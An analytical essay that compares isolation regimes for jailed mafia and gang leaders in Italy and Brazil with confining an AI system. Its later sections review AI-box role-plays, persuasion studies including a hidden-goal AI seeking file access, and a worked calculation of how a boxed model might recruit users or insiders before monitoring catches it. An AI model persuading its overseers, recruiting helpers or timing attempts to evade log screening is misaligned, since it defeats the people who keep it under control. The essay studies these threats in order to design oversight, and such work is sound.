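A gang leader whose phone is confiscated can still pass messages through visitors, letters and guards. Isolation regimes, such as the American Special Administrative Measures, aim to restrict all these channels at once. Italy has isolated hundreds of mafia prisoners at a time since 1992, and Brazil began moving gang leaders to federal isolation prisons in 2006.

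### Italy's Article 41-bis

The Italian government created its isolation regime by decree on 8 June 1992, two weeks after Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian mafia, killed the judge Giovanni Falcone with a bomb at Capaci. Parliament confirmed the decree that August, after a second bomb killed the prosecutor Paolo Borsellino. Italian courts later found that bosses in prison at the time had helped decide to carry out both attacks.

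The regime is named after Article 41-bis of the prison law. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Morabito v. Italy* (2025), the justice minister can impose it for four years on people convicted of serious crimes such as belonging to a mafia. The minister can extend it by two years at a time, as long as the prisoner can still keep in contact with his organisation. The law also covers people awaiting trial.

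In about 2011 the 41-bis regime held 690 prisoners, up from 573 in May 2008. Blitz Quotidiano reported that 266 of them belonged to the Camorra of Naples, 244 to the Sicilian mafia and 121 to the 'Ndrangheta of Calabria. The total has since been a little above 700. L'Unione Sarda's *The Casalesi, the Casamonicas and Riina's killer* describes the 85 prisoners under 41-bis at Sassari in Sardinia as nearly all mafia bosses, with a few people convicted of terrorism. L'Unione Sarda also reported that the state has finished another wing for 92 prisoners at Cagliari, despite local opposition.

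Most mafia prisoners are held in the high-security circuit, a set of separate wings that holds roughly 9,000 people, rather than under 41-bis. Politicians and newspapers often call both "high security", but the two allow very different amounts of contact.

| Contact | High-security circuit | Article 41-bis |
|---|---|---|
| Family visits | Usually up to four a month | One a month, for an hour, behind glass and recorded |
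| Telephone | Usually two calls a month before a 2024 reform | None, or one recorded ten-minute call in a month without a visit |
| Mail | Staff read it only if a judge orders it | Staff read it with a judge's authorisation, except letters to and from lawyers |
| Other prisoners | Shared wings | Groups of at most four |
| Lawyers | Private meetings | Private meetings |

A specialised unit of the prison police guards the 41-bis wings and rotates its officers, which gives a prisoner less time to corrupt any one of them. Each prisoner gets about 12 hours of family visits a year. Rayful Edmond, who spent two or more hours a day on the telephone at Lewisburg, would have used that up in less than a week. A prisoner could easily pass on an order to kill in 12 hours a year, but could not run a drug business in detail.

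Italy has been more permissive than the Netherlands about contact with lawyers. A 2025 Dutch law limits prisoners similar to those held under 41-bis to two lawyers. In 2009 Italy limited how often 41-bis prisoners could meet their lawyers, but the Constitutional Court struck down the limit in 2013. In 2022 the court also stopped prisons from reading letters between these prisoners and their lawyers.

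### Messages that got out anyway

Maria Angela Di Trapani was the daughter of one Palermo boss and the wife of another, Salvatore "Salvino" Madonia. According to OCCRP's *Italy Arrests 25, Including Cosa Nostra "Mistress"*, she was in prison from 2008 to 2015 for delivering orders from her husband and his two brothers, who were all in jail. All three men were apparently under 41-bis when she delivered the orders, and Salvino was still under it at Sassari years later. Glass stops a visitor from carrying out a note, and a microphone lets an officer listen, but a husband and wife can allude to people and events that the officer has never heard of.

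In 2013 investigators secretly recorded Salvatore Riina, the head of Cosa Nostra, telling another prisoner in the exercise yard of a Milan prison that he wanted the prosecutor Nino Di Matteo dead. Riina had been under 41-bis for twenty years. In response, the state strengthened Di Matteo's guard, and nobody attacked him. But newspapers then published the transcripts, so anyone in Sicily willing to act for Riina could read what he wanted.

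Nobody knows how often this happens. From 2020 to 2022, a committee of the Italian parliament, the Commissione parlamentare antimafia, examined whether 41-bis stops mafia prisoners from giving orders. Its report, *Regime carcerario ai sensi dell'articolo 41-bis dell'ordinamento penitenziario* (2022), describes how it questioned prison directors, commanders and officers about how prisoners communicate with one another and with people outside. Such witnesses know where the weak points are, but not how often prisoners use them.

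### The Palermo investigation of 2025

On 11 February 2025 more than 1,200 officers raided Cosa Nostra in and around Palermo, and the authorities arrested 181 people. The BBC's *Italian police arrest 181 in bid to stop Mafia rebuilding in Sicily* reported that, according to investigators, jailed bosses had kept working through encrypted phones. At least 33 of the suspects were already in custody for something else, according to Prima Pagina News' *Mafia* (2025). Palermo's chief prosecutor, Maurizio de Lucia, said that "being inside the prison or being outside the prison makes no difference". One prisoner had ordered a beating and watched it live by video link.

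The 41-bis regime would be close to worthless if that were true of its prisoners, but the national anti-mafia prosecutor, Giovanni Melillo, was talking about the high-security circuit when he said that the mafia controlled it. UILPA Polizia Penitenziaria's *Carceri* (2025), a statement from a prison officers' union, also placed the phones above all in that circuit. Two months later Antonio Balsamo, an Italian judge who sat in the Morabito case, wrote that new communication tools had recently let jailed bosses who were not under 41-bis order violent reprisals. None of the three mentioned a phone in a 41-bis cell.

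This evidence for the regime is weaker than it looks. About 7% of the prisoners in the two groups together are under 41-bis. If they were as likely as the others to turn up in such a case, there would still be an 8% chance that 33 suspects picked at random included none of them. The comparison favours the regime somewhat more than this suggests, because the regime holds the most senior bosses, who have the most orders to give. But investigators who follow phones will mostly find people with phones, and would miss a wife who remembers a sentence from a monthly visit.

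The case also rests on accusations. A few days after the raids, judges had kept 141 of the 181 in prison and put 11 under house arrest, according to Gazzetta del Sud's *Blitz antimafia a Palermo. Regge l'impianto accusatorio* (2025). The judges therefore took the evidence seriously, but nobody had yet proved it. In a similar case in Catania, investigators believed that bosses who had been in prison for years were running their clan on illicit phones (ANSA, 2024). That case is harder to classify because the investigators did not say which regime the bosses were under.

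Cosa Nostra had long passed messages on slips of paper and had recently begun using an encrypted platform called Number 1BC, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2025). Encryption did not protect the Palermo suspects from a microphone in one man's home, which recorded him and a visitor complaining that their connection had dropped. BBC's *Sicily's gangsters complain they can't get the staff* reports that the two men said the names of several mafia figures aloud as they tried to restore it. As with the messages that led Dutch police to Inez Weski, the useful evidence came from outside the prison.

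When members of parliament asked what he would do about the phones, the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, listed more searches, about 3,000 detectors, transfers for prisoners caught with a phone, and a trial of shielding at two prisons. His reply, the Ministero della Giustizia's *Interrogazione a risposta scritta n. 4-04346* (2025), contains no plan to put more prisoners under 41-bis. Isolating all 9,000 high-security prisoners would take a huge number of staff and be hard to justify for those who have nobody to command.

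### Murders of officials before and after 1992

*Organized Crime, Violence and State Response* (Carrozzo Magli, 2024), an economics thesis from the University of Bologna, is the most direct attempt to measure the regime's effect. It covers 25 provinces in Sicily, Calabria, Campania and Apulia from 1950 to 2012. Carrozzo Magli used lists kept by two anti-mafia associations to count the prosecutors, politicians and police officers murdered by organised crime, about 200 in all.

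Carrozzo Magli's main subject is the confiscation of mafia property, which a 1982 law made possible. Up to 1992, every 60 to 65 confiscated properties were associated with roughly one additional murder of an official. After that the relationship disappeared, although the state was confiscating far more property. He argues that confiscation gives a mafia a reason to attack the state, but harsh imprisonment deters it from doing so.

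To test the second half of this, he compared the number of 41-bis prisoners linked to each province with the number of murders there. He controlled for lasting differences between provinces, nationwide changes from year to year, and population, education and employment. Over the whole period, each additional prisoner under 41-bis was associated with 0.005 fewer murders of officials per province per year. For 1992 to 2012 alone, the figure was 0.099, about twenty times as large.

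The larger figure can't be the effect of isolation. The data imply that an average province had about 21 prisoners under 41-bis after 1992. Multiplying 21 by 0.099 and by 25 provinces gives about 52 murders prevented each year, but these regions had no more than about 20 even in the worst year of the whole period. The smaller figure gives between two and three a year, which is at least possible. The gap probably arises because the shorter period starts in 1992, near the peak of the violence. Palermo had many more murders than other provinces, so its murder count could fall further, and it probably also had many bosses under 41-bis. If so, the comparison would show a strong link between isolation and fewer murders even if isolation had no effect.

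Carrozzo Magli presents the results as correlations because the thesis can't separate the effect of isolation from other changes at the time. Mass confiscation and 41-bis both began in late 1992. A corruption scandal was bringing down the parties that had governed Italy since the war, and the two bombings had turned the public against the mafia. In January 1993, police caught Riina, who had led the campaign against the state. The thesis also counts only murders of officials, so a boss who quietly ran a drug business from his cell would not affect the result.

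### The state's case

Balsamo gives the fullest argument for the regime in his separate opinion in the Morabito case. Before 1992, he writes, mafia bosses in prison kept their rank, exchanged information and ordered crimes, and their families often passed on the orders. Since the state began isolating them, Italy has gone thirty years without another large mafia bombing campaign. He adds that the state has a duty to protect the lives of people these bosses might order killed.

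The thirty years of quiet are real, but their timing doesn't clearly show that 41-bis caused them. Cosa Nostra bombed Florence, Milan and Rome in 1993, when the regime was already in force, and Balsamo describes those attacks as a reaction to it. In November 1993 Justice Minister Giovanni Conso let 41-bis lapse for more than 300 prisoners, and the campaign ended within a few months. Supporters of 41-bis can reply that the most dangerous bosses stayed isolated, while critics can argue that the bombings stopped because the mafia had achieved part of what it wanted or because the police had arrested Riina.

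The mafia's hostility to 41-bis is another argument for the regime. A list of demands attributed to Riina, though its authenticity is disputed, included abolishing 41-bis. Di Matteo, the prosecutor whom Riina wanted dead, has said that mobsters fear 41-bis but not prison. According to Análisis Urbano (2025), Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni said the day before the Palermo raids that wiretaps of bosses complaining about her refusal to relax the regime were a sign she was on the right track. The anger shows that the regime hurts bosses. It is less clear whether it stops their orders, because a man who sees his family for an hour a month through glass would hate the regime even if all his orders still got through.

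Some prisoners under 41-bis also decide to testify. Balsamo cites an informer in the last trial over the Capaci bombing who called his eleven years under the regime "blessed" because they had made him the person he had become. An informer's testimony can harm a mafia more than the loss of one boss's orders. But cooperating with prosecutors is also the surest way out of 41-bis, so prisoners have a reason to tell them what they want to hear. Critics object that the regime pressures prisoners to talk, although its official purpose is prevention.

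### São Paulo, May 2006

Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) began as a prison gang in 1993 at Taubaté, in the state of São Paulo. The year before, police had killed 111 inmates while putting down a riot at another prison in the state. In February 2001 the PCC used smuggled phones to start revolts in 29 prisons at once. São Paulo responded with its own isolation regime, which Brazil adopted nationally in 2003. The regime kept prisoners alone for 22 hours a day, for up to 360 days at first.

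On 11 May 2006 the state moved 765 prisoners whom it linked to the PCC to a single prison at Presidente Venceslau, hoping to disrupt the gang. It also moved the gang's leader, Marco Willians Herbas Camacho, known as Marcola. The plan had already leaked. Police chiefs had described it to a closed session of a congressional committee, and a sound technician had sold a recording of the session to two lawyers for 200 reais, less than $100 at the time.

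The next day prisoners rebelled in more than 70 prisons, and gang members outside began shooting police officers and burning buses. São Paulo, a city of over ten million people, largely shut down. Ignacio Cano and Alberto Alvadia of the State University of Rio de Janeiro later counted 564 people killed by gunfire in the state over ten days, 59 of them public officials. The police killed many of the others, some in what look like executions. *São Paulo sob achaque* (2011), a report by Harvard Law School's human rights clinic and the Brazilian group Justiça Global, blames police corruption as well as the transfers for the attacks. Officers had kidnapped Marcola's stepson the year before and demanded a ransom.

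On 14 May officials flew a lawyer to see Marcola in isolation, and the attacks soon faded. The state denied making a deal. If Marcola did call them off, he was still in command after three days in isolation, and the state needed his authority to end the attacks. As in Italy, the isolation regime was meant to stop the violence but became one of the reasons for it. That August gang members kidnapped a television reporter and made his network broadcast a video attacking the regime.

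### The federal prisons

Brazil opened its first federal maximum-security prison at Catanduvas, in Paraná, in June 2006. A prisoner in the federal system has a cell to himself and may be thousands of kilometres from his gang. But São Paulo kept Marcola and most of the PCC's leadership in its own prisons until February 2019, partly because it feared a repeat of the May 2006 attacks. It then sent 22 of them to the federal system. At the same time, the federal government restricted family visits to conversations through glass or by video.

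No wave of attacks followed. The state had put extra police on the streets, and the PCC was by then exporting cocaine through Brazilian ports, so it had much more to lose and little to gain from a war with the police. In 2023 federal police arrested gang members over a plan to attack Sergio Moro, who had been justice minister during the transfer, and Lincoln Gakiya, the prosecutor who had requested it. So the gang seems to have still wanted revenge after its leaders lost easy access to phones.

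The effect of the transfers is hard to measure. São Paulo's murder rate had fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people around 2000 to well under 10 before the leaders left, and the PCC may have been partly responsible for the fall. *Pax Monopolista and Crime* (Biderman et al., 2019) found that violent crime fell modestly in the city's poor neighbourhoods after the gang took control of them. A gang with no rivals has fewer people to fight and good reasons to keep the police away. The murder rate could therefore be low whether the leaders had lost their power or still held a great deal of it.

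*Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (2019), by Benjamin Lessing and Graham Denyer Willis, looks at command more directly, using hundreds of documents that the authorities had seized from the PCC. The gang supplied drugs on credit, recorded members' debts and offences, and used the profits to help prisoners' families. It usually suspended or expelled members who broke its rules, rather than attacking them. An organisation with written records and regular procedures can carry on without asking its leader about each decision. The documents predate the 2019 transfers, so they can't show how well the gang managed afterwards.

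Transfers can also spread a gang. In the late 1990s, São Paulo sent several of the PCC's founders to prisons in other states, where they recruited new members. By several accounts, two men from the Amazon met members of the large southern gangs in federal prisons and went home to build the Família do Norte, which later fought the PCC. Italy tries to avoid this by forming each group of four from prisoners who have no ties to one another.

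### Whether harsher imprisonment strengthens gangs

Lessing, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues in *Counterproductive Punishment* (2017) that tougher sentencing can give a prison gang more power. The gang controls life inside, so it can reward or hurt anyone who arrives. A drug dealer who expects to go to prison has a reason to obey it now, even if he has never met a member.

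Let *s* be the chance that the dealer goes to a prison the gang controls, *H* the harm he would suffer there as its enemy, and *B* what he gains by defying it today. He obeys if *sH* is greater than *B*. Suppose he thinks *s* is 20% and would pay 100,000 reais to avoid the harm. The gang can then demand up to 20,000 reais from him. If a crackdown doubles *s* to 40%, the gang can demand up to 40,000. Longer sentences and worse conditions also let the gang demand more, because they raise *H*. He would spend more time under the gang's control and need its protection more.

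São Paulo's prison population grew several times over while the PCC rose from one prison to control of most of the state's system. This fits well with the idea that locking up more people strengthens gangs. But the prison population and the PCC could both have grown for other reasons, such as the cocaine trade, and the state might have locked up more people because gangs were getting stronger.

Lessing's argument is a stronger objection to mass imprisonment than to isolating a few hundred leaders. A boss under 41-bis never meets new arrivals, so he can't threaten them in person, but his gang may still be able to. Balsamo writes that bosses outside the regime have dominated other prisoners, and Melillo's description of the high-security circuit suggests the same. If a state isolates leaders but leaves everyone else in gang-controlled wings, most of Lessing's mechanism remains in place. Lessing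 also doesn't oppose all enforcement. Carrozzo Magli cites his work on drug wars as evidence that enforcement can reduce attacks on the state.

### The supermax study

American officials often defend supermax prisons, which hold people in near-constant solitary confinement, by saying that removing the worst prisoners makes the others safer. Chad Briggs, Jody Sundt and Thomas Castellano tested this claim in *The Effect of Supermaximum Security Prisons on Aggregate Levels of Institutional Violence* (2003). They checked whether the monthly number of assaults in the prison systems of Arizona, Illinois and Minnesota changed when each state opened a supermax, and used Utah, which had not opened one in that period, as a comparison.

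Prisoners attacked one another as often as before in all three states. Assaults on staff fell in Illinois and did not change in Minnesota, while injuries to staff rose temporarily in Arizona.

The study is better designed than anything on 41-bis or the Brazilian transfers, but it measured violence inside prisons, not the orders prisoners sent out. A supermax could cut off a gang leader completely without reducing fights in the other prisons, which hold most of the system's inmates. The study does count against one argument for isolation, that violence comes mainly from a few individuals and will leave with them, since other prisoners seem to take their place.

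### Who commands when the leader is cut off

Cosa Nostra did not formally replace Riina, who remained its head through almost 25 years of isolation. During that time, the commission through which the Palermo bosses had settled disputes and approved important murders stopped meeting. Bosses met to revive it in May 2018, six months after Riina died, and police arrested many of them that December. The 2025 raids were also meant to stop bosses from rebuilding it. Isolating Riina may have weakened Cosa Nostra's central command more than his death would have, because he could not govern and the organisation could not replace him.

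Cosa Nostra still had a leader in Bernardo Provenzano, Riina's old ally, who ran much of it from hiding until 2006 using typed notes. He preferred bribery and business to bombings, and the attacks on the state stopped under him. Isolation may have helped by silencing Riina, who wanted the attacks, but their end does not show that isolation stopped prisoners from directing crime in general.

A messenger can also become a leader. Two years after Di Trapani finished her sentence for carrying the Madonias' orders, police arrested her again, and investigators said she had at times run two of Palermo's clans. In Catania, investigators saw a conflict between young members and the older bosses who were trying to govern them by phone. A leader who can send only a few messages has to leave most decisions to someone else, who may come to want control over all of them.

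The PCC was better prepared for this. It runs its business through committees, each responsible for an area such as drugs, lawyers or the streets, and prosecutors say that after 2019 a man outside prison known as Tuta took over much of the daily command. Bolivian police arrested him in 2025. Marcola's authority came into question in early 2024, when three other leaders in the federal system turned against him. A prison had recorded him calling one of them a psychopath, and prosecutors used the recording at that man's murder trial. Each side said it had expelled the other, and members outside largely stayed with Marcola. Isolation probably made it harder for the leaders to settle the quarrel, but news of it still reached members outside.

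If a developer isolated one copy of an AI model for misbehaving, other copies that shared its aims could carry on without its orders or a deputy to replace it. To stop them, the developer would have to isolate every copy, including those that had done nothing suspicious.

### Giuseppe Morabito and the legal limits

Giuseppe Morabito, a leader of the 'Ndrangheta, was about 70 when police caught him in 2004. The justice minister put him under 41-bis and renewed the order every two years. He could not use a telephone, could see only relatives, and could spend at most two hours a day outdoors. Doctors noticed possible signs of mental decline in 2014. In May 2020 an expert appointed by a Rome court diagnosed dementia that significantly affected his mental capacity, and said Morabito had tried to hide it.

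The Rome court kept him under 41-bis anyway. It relied on prison doctors' notes that he seemed lucid, and on secret recordings of his family visits, in which he complained about the authorities and heard news from outside. Hospital doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in July 2022. On 3 November 2022 a Milan court acquitted him of attacking prison officers, by reason of insanity. On the same day the Rome court ruled that he could still keep in contact with his criminal organisation.

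The Italian government argued that these were different questions, because a man might fail to follow a long hearing and still pass on an order. The argument has some force, because an order can contain very little. But in April 2025 the European Court of Human Rights decided by six votes to one that Italy had subjected Morabito to inhuman or degrading treatment. Without a detailed explanation from a specialist, the judges did not see how somebody who could not understand his own conduct could maintain "meaningful contact" with a criminal organisation. They thought the recordings showed only that he had received information. They also criticised the Italian authorities for not considering his request to relax some of the restrictions.

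Balsamo cast the dissenting vote because he thought the majority had departed from the court's case law. In 2018 the court had ruled against Italy for keeping Provenzano under 41-bis while his mind was failing, but only for a renewal in which the authorities had not assessed his mental state. In Morabito's case the Italian courts had considered the medical evidence and rejected it.

The judgment does not threaten the regime as a whole. The court repeated that 41-bis serves a preventive purpose and that long periods under it can be lawful. It found that Morabito had received adequate medical care and that Italy could keep him in prison. But it required Italy to make a fresh assessment at each renewal and to give more detailed and compelling reasons as the years pass. Such an assessment is hard to make when isolation works, because a prisoner who sends no messages might have lost the ability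 to send them or might only lack the opportunity. Italian ministers have therefore relied on a prisoner's former rank, whether his organisation still exists and whether he has renounced it. An old man who refuses to renounce the mafia can meet all three conditions even if he can no longer direct anyone.

41-bis also harms healthy prisoners and prisoners' families. The court has accepted in many cases that isolation without enough mental and physical stimulation damages people's minds and social abilities in the long run, though it declined to speculate about whether 41-bis had sped up Morabito's dementia. Relatives in Sicily or Calabria may have to travel to Sardinia for a one-hour visit behind glass. Alfredo Cospito, an anarchist whom the minister placed under 41-bis in 2022 over his writings from prison, went on hunger strike for about six months in protest. The Italian Constitutional Court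 has removed restrictions that did nothing to block messages, including a ban on cooking, and in 2025 it struck down the two-hour limit on time outdoors.

In May 2023 Morabito was moved to hospital under house arrest for surgery, which ended the 41-bis order, and he returned to an ordinary wing that June. The minister put him back under 41-bis in November, when he was 89. Another expert reported in October 2024 that his ability to understand was severely limited, if not entirely gone. The European Court did not rule on this second period because the Italian courts were still considering it.

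## Whether text alone can win over the people who guard an AI system

Unlike an isolated mafia boss, a newly built AI system has no organisation outside to help it. It would have to win over the people who read its text, whose job includes keeping it confined. The evidence on whether it could do this comes from informal role-plays, which began in 2002, and from much larger experiments on how conversations with AI change people's opinions.

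### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who said that no words could make them release an AI they had decided to keep confined. He offered to play the AI while they played its gatekeeper in a private text chat of at least two hours, and to pay any gatekeeper who still refused to release him at the end. Nathan Russell, who played for $10 that March, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 in July, both let him out.

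Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game. The AI player may lie, but may not bribe or threaten the other player in real life. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so tricking him into releasing it by accident does not count. He must keep talking until the time is up, but he can be as stubborn as he likes and can even drop out of character. He alone decides, and he may not consult friends. Both players keep everything except the outcome secret unless they agree otherwise.

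His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He therefore won both small-stakes games and one of the three large-stakes games, which might mean that gatekeepers resist better when they have more to lose. But if his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, they would have included both small-stakes games 30% of the time.

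Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games. According to LessWrong, he set no time limit and approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him. Both men got out in many of their games, but not all.

Tuxedage wrote in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that the AI player rarely wins. Later in 2013, two gatekeepers each paid $300 to play against him and agreed to pay another $750 if they lost. Both refused to release him, one after two and a half hours and the other after five. One of them, Alexei, had given him a 2% chance of winning, but said afterwards that he himself had nearly given in. Tuxedage then won another game and reported a record of three wins and three losses. That record seems to include a game he won as gatekeeper, so he would have won two of his five games as the AI.

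### What the games can show

Some people who were sure they would refuse were persuaded. Datawitch, who wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, expected an easy win against a housemate but gave in after about four hours. This is good evidence against the common assumption that if you can't think of an argument that would persuade you, none exists.

We can't infer from the games how often gatekeepers give in, because the players volunteered and could choose whether to report the result. One commenter on Datawitch's account, who had won as gatekeeper, wondered how many other gatekeepers had won as they expected and never mentioned it. If gatekeepers gave in 5% of the time, and players reported every release but only a tenth of the refusals, about a third of the reported games would end in release.

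Keeping the transcripts secret makes the results harder to interpret. Yudkowsky didn't want people to read a transcript and decide that they would have resisted, when he might have used a different argument on them. That is a fair point, but secrecy would also hide a bribe, or a gatekeeper who gave in to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Other people read the logs of at least two of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Another of Datawitch's commenters suggested that a trusted third party could go further and report whether the gatekeeper had given in because of a bribe or a wish for publicity. This would answer much of the objection without publishing the conversation.

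It is also unclear how a human player's results carry over to an AI. A more capable system might be more persuasive than Yudkowsky, and it could keep trying for years instead of hours. But a gatekeeper in a game knows that nothing dangerous will get out and risks some money and pride, whereas a real guard could lose a job or cause a disaster.

The scoring also favours the gatekeeper. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost after two hours and 20 minutes. By then the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and released microscopic robots it had designed into the atmosphere. Under Yudkowsky's rules this did not count as letting the AI out, but a developer would surely think the box had failed. Guards at a Baltimore jail similarly brought in phones without letting anybody out.

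*The AGI Containment Problem* cites the games to support its advice against holding two-way conversations with a sufficiently capable untrusted system. The advice may be sensible, but the games support it only weakly, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### How far conversation with AI changes opinions

Persuasion experiments have proper comparison groups and far more participants. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for it. The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o, moved them 11.8 points further than a control group that had no such conversation. A month after one of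 the experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, and a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with people, depending on the group of human persuaders.

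Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. A guard who relies on a sense of being deceived may therefore miss many false claims.

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring if a reader talks to a system once, but one who talks to it every day may hear the same case again before the effect has faded.

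These effects are large for politics, but their implications for a guard are unclear. A guard who rated releasing a system at 5 out of 100 and then moved up by 13 points would still be clearly opposed, at 18. Unlike a guard, participants also had no duty to resist and lost nothing by changing their minds. But a typical conversation in the comparison with experts lasted 14 minutes, and a guard would spend far longer with a system.

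### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

Changing someone's mind seems to be different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI encouraged people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. This raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral conversation. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures.

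The effect on opinions came mainly from people who did not support the cause, while the effect on signing the petition came mainly from people who already did. If guards respond the same way, a developer should worry more about a guard who already thinks the system deserves more freedom than about one who firmly opposes its release. But signing a petition is easy and breaks no rule, so the comparison may not hold.

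Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also measures both beliefs and behaviour. Its nine studies, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, compare people who talked with a model about public policy, money or health to people who read information cards. The participants were again making their own choices.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a gatekeeper's decision, in *LLM Wardens*. They gave an AI a hidden goal in four tasks and had 120 people make decisions with its help. In one task, a coding assistant tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. Across the four tasks, people made the decision that served the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time.

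That figure doesn't measure the effect of persuasion alone, because some people would have made the same choice anyway. The sample is also small. Each person met the hidden-goal AI in two of the four tasks, so about 60 people met it in each task. And the users were free to share the folder, whereas a guard has promised not to open the box.

None of these experiments measures whether people will agree to break a rule they have promised to keep. The role-plays ask people to do this, but only within a game. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes the threat as acknowledged but "not yet systematically studied". In a better test, researchers might pay people to guard a harmless secret, with a substantial bonus for keeping it. They could then compare how many reveal it to an AI, to a person and in response to a plain written request, and how many report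 the attempt.

### Users who took a model's side

In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its model LaMDA used discriminatory language. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts how he came to believe the model was sentient while talking with it. Lemoine published some of the conversations, and Google dismissed him, saying he had violated its employment and data security policies. He is the closest real example of a tester who broke an employer's rules for a model's sake. But he acted on sincere beliefs, and there is no sign that LaMDA had a plan to recruit him. One employee's case is also weak evidence of how others would react.

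Many more people sided with GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it released GPT-5, and users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. The company restored it within 24 hours, according to Gizmochina's *Over 22000 sign petition to save GPT-4o as OpenAI retires popular model* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying customers needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model's style.

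In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users planned street protests outside OpenAI's offices and complained about getting only two weeks' notice. More than 22,000 people signed a petition, and some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI retired the model anyway, pointing out that only 0.1% of users still used it. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) was still asking OpenAI to restore access for paying users.

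Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied the first protests by analysing 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X over nine days. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment, such as calling the model a friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Other users had built the model into their work. Lai concluded that attachment alone did not drive the collective protest, and that the key factor was that OpenAI forced users to switch. Her sample covers only people angry enough to post, so it can't show how most users felt.

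The campaigners emphasise practical benefits in their own evidence. In a press release, the #keep4o Community describes a survey of 604 people and argues that losing GPT-4o would particularly harm disabled users. Campaigners ran the survey themselves, so it probably over-represents people the model had helped. Users have also complained about Google's plans for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, objects to companies withdrawing models abruptly and without explanation. People make similar complaints when a company discontinues ordinary software.

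Ordinary customer anger, and real attachment in some cases, seems enough to explain the protests. None of these accounts shows GPT-4o asking its users to campaign, so this was not a case of a model directing people outside. The protests show that a model can gain supporters without trying to, and that those supporters can change a company's decision within a day. If a developer released a model and only later decided to box it, people outside would already want it back.

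### A prisoner's leverage and a machine's

Crime leaders rarely depend on persuasion alone to get help. Tavon White could pay officers, and Ridouan Taghi had a cousin on his legal team. The table compares a crime leader's means of getting help with those a text-only system would have.

| Means | Crime leader in prison | Text-only AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Profits from crime | None, though its answers may be valuable to a reader |
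| Threats | Members outside can carry them out | Nobody to carry them out until it has recruited someone |
| Earlier loyalty | Relatives, gang members and people who owe favours | None for a new system, but some for one that already has users |
| People within reach | Staff, visitors, lawyers and approved contacts | A few readers in a strict box, or millions of users in a public product |
| Time with the same person | Often months or years | As much as the developer allows |
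| After a failed attempt | May lose privileges, but can try again | The developer can read the exchange, then retrain or shut down the model |

A boxed system is much weaker than a crime leader by most of these measures. Its main advantage is the number of people it can talk to, which depends on the developer. If only five employees may read its output, it has fewer people to persuade than most prisoners do.

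Suppose a model tries to recruit a million users one after another, and one in 100,000 would do something serious for it. By the end, it would have found about ten recruits. But if the developer screens one conversation in 1,000 and recognises a tenth of the attempts it screens, it would catch about 100 attempts, and the model would have only a 9% chance of finding its first recruit before the developer first caught it. The model would have a better chance if it made all its attempts at once, because it might have ten recruits before anyone reads a log.

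Those recruits would also be less useful than an insider. A user can campaign, spend money or pass on a message, but usually can't give the model wider access to the developer's computers. An employee can, and trying to persuade one employee leaves much less text for a monitor to find. A model would therefore have to choose between trying to persuade many people with little power, which is easy to detect, and trying to persuade a few who could do more for it.

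A crime leader also knows a lot about the people he approaches. Experiments suggest that such knowledge helps an AI less than one might expect. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models information about a participant added less than half a point, on average, to their persuasive effect. Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving the AI a short personality profile. But these studies used only a few facts about strangers, and a system that has talked to the same reader for months would know much more.

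### Who should read the output, and for how long

Yudkowsky's gatekeeper both talks to the AI and has sole power to release it. A developer can separate these jobs, just as the staff who read prisoners' mail do not decide when a prisoner goes free. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* proposed that only a small, vetted group talk to the system, in short sessions, and that nobody in the group have the means to free it. A group member who was persuaded could still argue the system's case to the person who decides on its release, but that person would hear it from a colleague and have time to check it.

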